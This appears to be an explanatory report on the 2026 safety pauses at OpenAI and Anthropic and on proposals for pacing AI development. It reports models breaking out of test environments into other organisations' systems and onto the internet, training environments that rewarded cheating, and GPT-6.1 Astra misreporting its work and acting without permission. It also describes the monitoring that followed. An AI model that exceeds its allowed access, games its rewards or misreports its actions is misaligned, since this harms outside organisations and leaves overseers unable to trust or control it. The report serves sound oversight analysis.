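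Companies have complained of the opposite problem. Meta objected to the code, and Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The paperwork is considerable, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This seems a modest burden for a company spending billions on a model, and small companies can submit less detailed reports. It would be harder to justify for models that are far from the most advanced. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold.

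Vagueness also adds to the burden, because a company can't be sure in advance that the AI Office will accept its margin. A fixed margin would remove that doubt, but nobody has enough evidence to choose one, and developers could respond by picking easier tests or higher tiers. The AI Office could instead ask every developer to state its allowances separately, as in the table, and compare them with what later tests find. After several years of reports, the Office would know how far developers' estimates usually fall short, and could set a minimum margin for that part of the error.

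## The AI training and release pauses of 2026

A developer whose safety margin has become too small can stop work while it improves its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The pauses used up time the companies had meant to spend on new models, and some of the safety work needed staff from other teams. Only the last pause in this table was not a response to an incident or a bad test result:

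| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better-secured research systems, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The breach, and signs that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
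| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Public release | Cancelled | None |
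| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for the next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment |

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

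The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to secure these systems and extend their monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It restarted that run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.

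Some of the burden continued after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If a cluster is already full, the monitored work has to shrink to about 83% (100/120) of its former size to make room.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, which is sensible when a model may be able to do a lot of damage in an hour.

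### Anthropic's pauses and the work it began in April

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its riskier training environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review.

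Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these pauses together with the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic had begun that effort in early April, more than three months before it disclosed the incidents. Researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

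Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Its teams had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some of these environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and put those back into training only after fixing them.

A freeze like this clears a backlog but does not stop another from forming. Suppose teams create 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting. A four-week freeze lets reviewers check 320, enough to clear the backlog and recheck some older environments. If work then resumes at the same rates, 200 will be waiting again ten weeks later. To avoid repeated freezes, the company needs more reviewing capacity than it expects to use, or a limit on how fast teams can add environments. Anthropic rebuilt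 its review process during the freeze but acknowledges that some faulty environments still got through.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused work again after one of its research models gained limited internet access during a training run in September. The second pause was wider than the first. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models.

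Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing a separate review of its agents' behaviour on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents search its research systems for weaknesses. They found some that nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. It also barred the models from the internet during training.

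The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether it had met its condition. Waymo, by comparison, must satisfy California's DMV before it can return to the state's freeways.

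### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the interview, points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

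Skipping a release so soon after the last one probably did OpenAI little harm, and the company hoped to train the same base model further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented it as an example of slowing down for safety. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model that misreports its work is both a poor product and a dangerous one. This case is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted.

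### Which problems had the companies listed?

The July incidents were mostly known unknowns. In 2023, OpenAI had listed cybersecurity and autonomy as dangerous abilities. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on its models' tendency to explain away evidence and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had already described in reports on earlier models.

Both companies misjudged where the trouble would occur. Their models gained access during evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In its security work that spring, Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

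Part of OpenAI's problem was also an unknown known, since it had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The September incident is even harder to call a surprise, because after July OpenAI knew that a model might reach the internet during research, even if it did not know which weakness remained.

The best candidate for an unlisted problem came from a different model, which OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of staff began using it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Early detection worked because the first users were a small group of staff.

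GPT-6.1 Astra is at the other extreme. OpenAI already had tests for honesty and for staying within instructions, along with the previous model's scores for comparison, so it only had to act on a bad result, not discover a new kind of danger.

Some of the new safeguards should also help with problems nobody has listed. Cutting off a model's internet access during training limits what it can do, whatever its reason for misbehaving. But monitors can only flag behaviour they recognise as worrying.

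### Had anyone set time aside?

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This suggests that its schedule had little slack. Anthropic did better in April, when it moved engineers before any of the July incidents came to light. But these engineers were not a reserve in the usual sense, because Anthropic had to stop developing features to free them. People who can change jobs are still useful in an emergency if managers are willing to give up the work those people were doing.

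The clearest case of time set aside in advance came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

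Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the delay could run past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work.

Anthropic also introduced a smaller but permanent reserve. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait applies even if staff have found no problem, so they will have at least two weeks to look for one.

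The record so far suggests that developers need much more slack than two weeks per model. OpenAI paused training twice, for 14 and 11 days. Those pauses took up 25 days, about a third of the 72 days between 21 July, when it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, and 1 October. Two pauses are too few for a reliable forecast, and they stopped different sets of work. But given that record, and especially since OpenAI expects to pause again, it would be unwise to plan the next ten weeks without allowing for interruptions.

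### The case for planned slack

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which requires coordination. In August, some of its leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more pacing across the industry. Anthropic itself wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

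The argument for coordination is that a delay sets a company back only if its rivals keep going. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival. A year's delay would use up all of it, and probably the lead over China as well. If every developer waited six weeks, though, their order would stay the same. A company with a three-month lead could therefore wait weeks on its own without losing it, but a reserve of a year or more would need a verifiable agreement.

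In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In his second essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits of advanced AI would be great. He instead wants to move slowly enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

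Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed number of weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's reassigned teams worked this way in April, returning to their old jobs only after meeting their exit criteria. A fixed delay is easier for outsiders to verify, but a company can spend six weeks without fixing anything.

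OpenAI's proposal is closer to Toner's. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is an organised argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

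Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea, but it adds less protection than it seems to. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, and judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so they would probably miss some of the same things. A case can also rest on an assumption that everyone shares and nobody has tested, like the original design assumption at Fukushima Daiichi that a tsunami would reach no higher than 3.1 metres.

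The main advantage of a safety case is that an expensive run pauses by default until its managers have shown why it should continue, rather than continuing until somebody finds a reason to stop it. This gives the managers a reason to allow time for the safety work when they plan the run.

### Objections to slowing down

President Trump has objected most strongly. In late September he told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop the country's progress because it was leading China "by a lot". That week he had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown.

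If the American lead is as large as Trump believes, the US can give up some of it for safety and stay ahead. If it is as small as Amodei believes, American companies could lose it if only they delayed for long, and the objection is much stronger. But some delays help protect the lead. Anthropic's six weeks are partly for securing its model weights, which a rival could steal to catch up overnight. Such delays are worthwhile even for someone who cares only about staying ahead of China.

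Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His view has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026 without a law or agreement requiring it.

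Voluntary delays are more reliable when a flaw would annoy a company's own customers, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, than when the harm would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic could afford its delay more easily than most, because it had raised $81 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before announcing the delay. A company that was short of money or far behind its rivals might not have waited.

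Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Suppose that advanced AI would bring the same benefit each year for *N* years, and that a catastrophe would forfeit all of it. Delaying by *T* years loses *T* years of benefit. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *Δp*, it saves *Δp* × *N* years of benefit on average, so it is worthwhile when

*Δp* > *T* / *N*

With *N* at 50, a one-year delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a six-week delay by only about 0.23 points. Counting the deaths and damage from a catastrophe would strengthen the case for delay, while counting the chance that a more reckless developer takes the lead would weaken it.

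Nobody knows *Δp*, and it depends on how people use the time. OpenAI repaired a list of weaknesses during its 11 days in September, which probably lowered the risk somewhat. It is much less clear what the industry would do with a year. The average also obscures who is harmed by a delay, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from a safer future. This is a good reason to make each delay as short as the safety work allows and to keep useful models available in the meantime.

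### After the White House accord

On 29 September, a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These measures could help a company notice a problem sooner but don't reserve time to fix it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026) reports.

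Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments before training and let regulators block training runs as well as releases. It would also put independent evaluators inside AI companies and include measures to control the pace of development.

Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

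OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' results, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Before adopting such limits, governments would need a test that every developer runs on the same text, and other tests for the abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.
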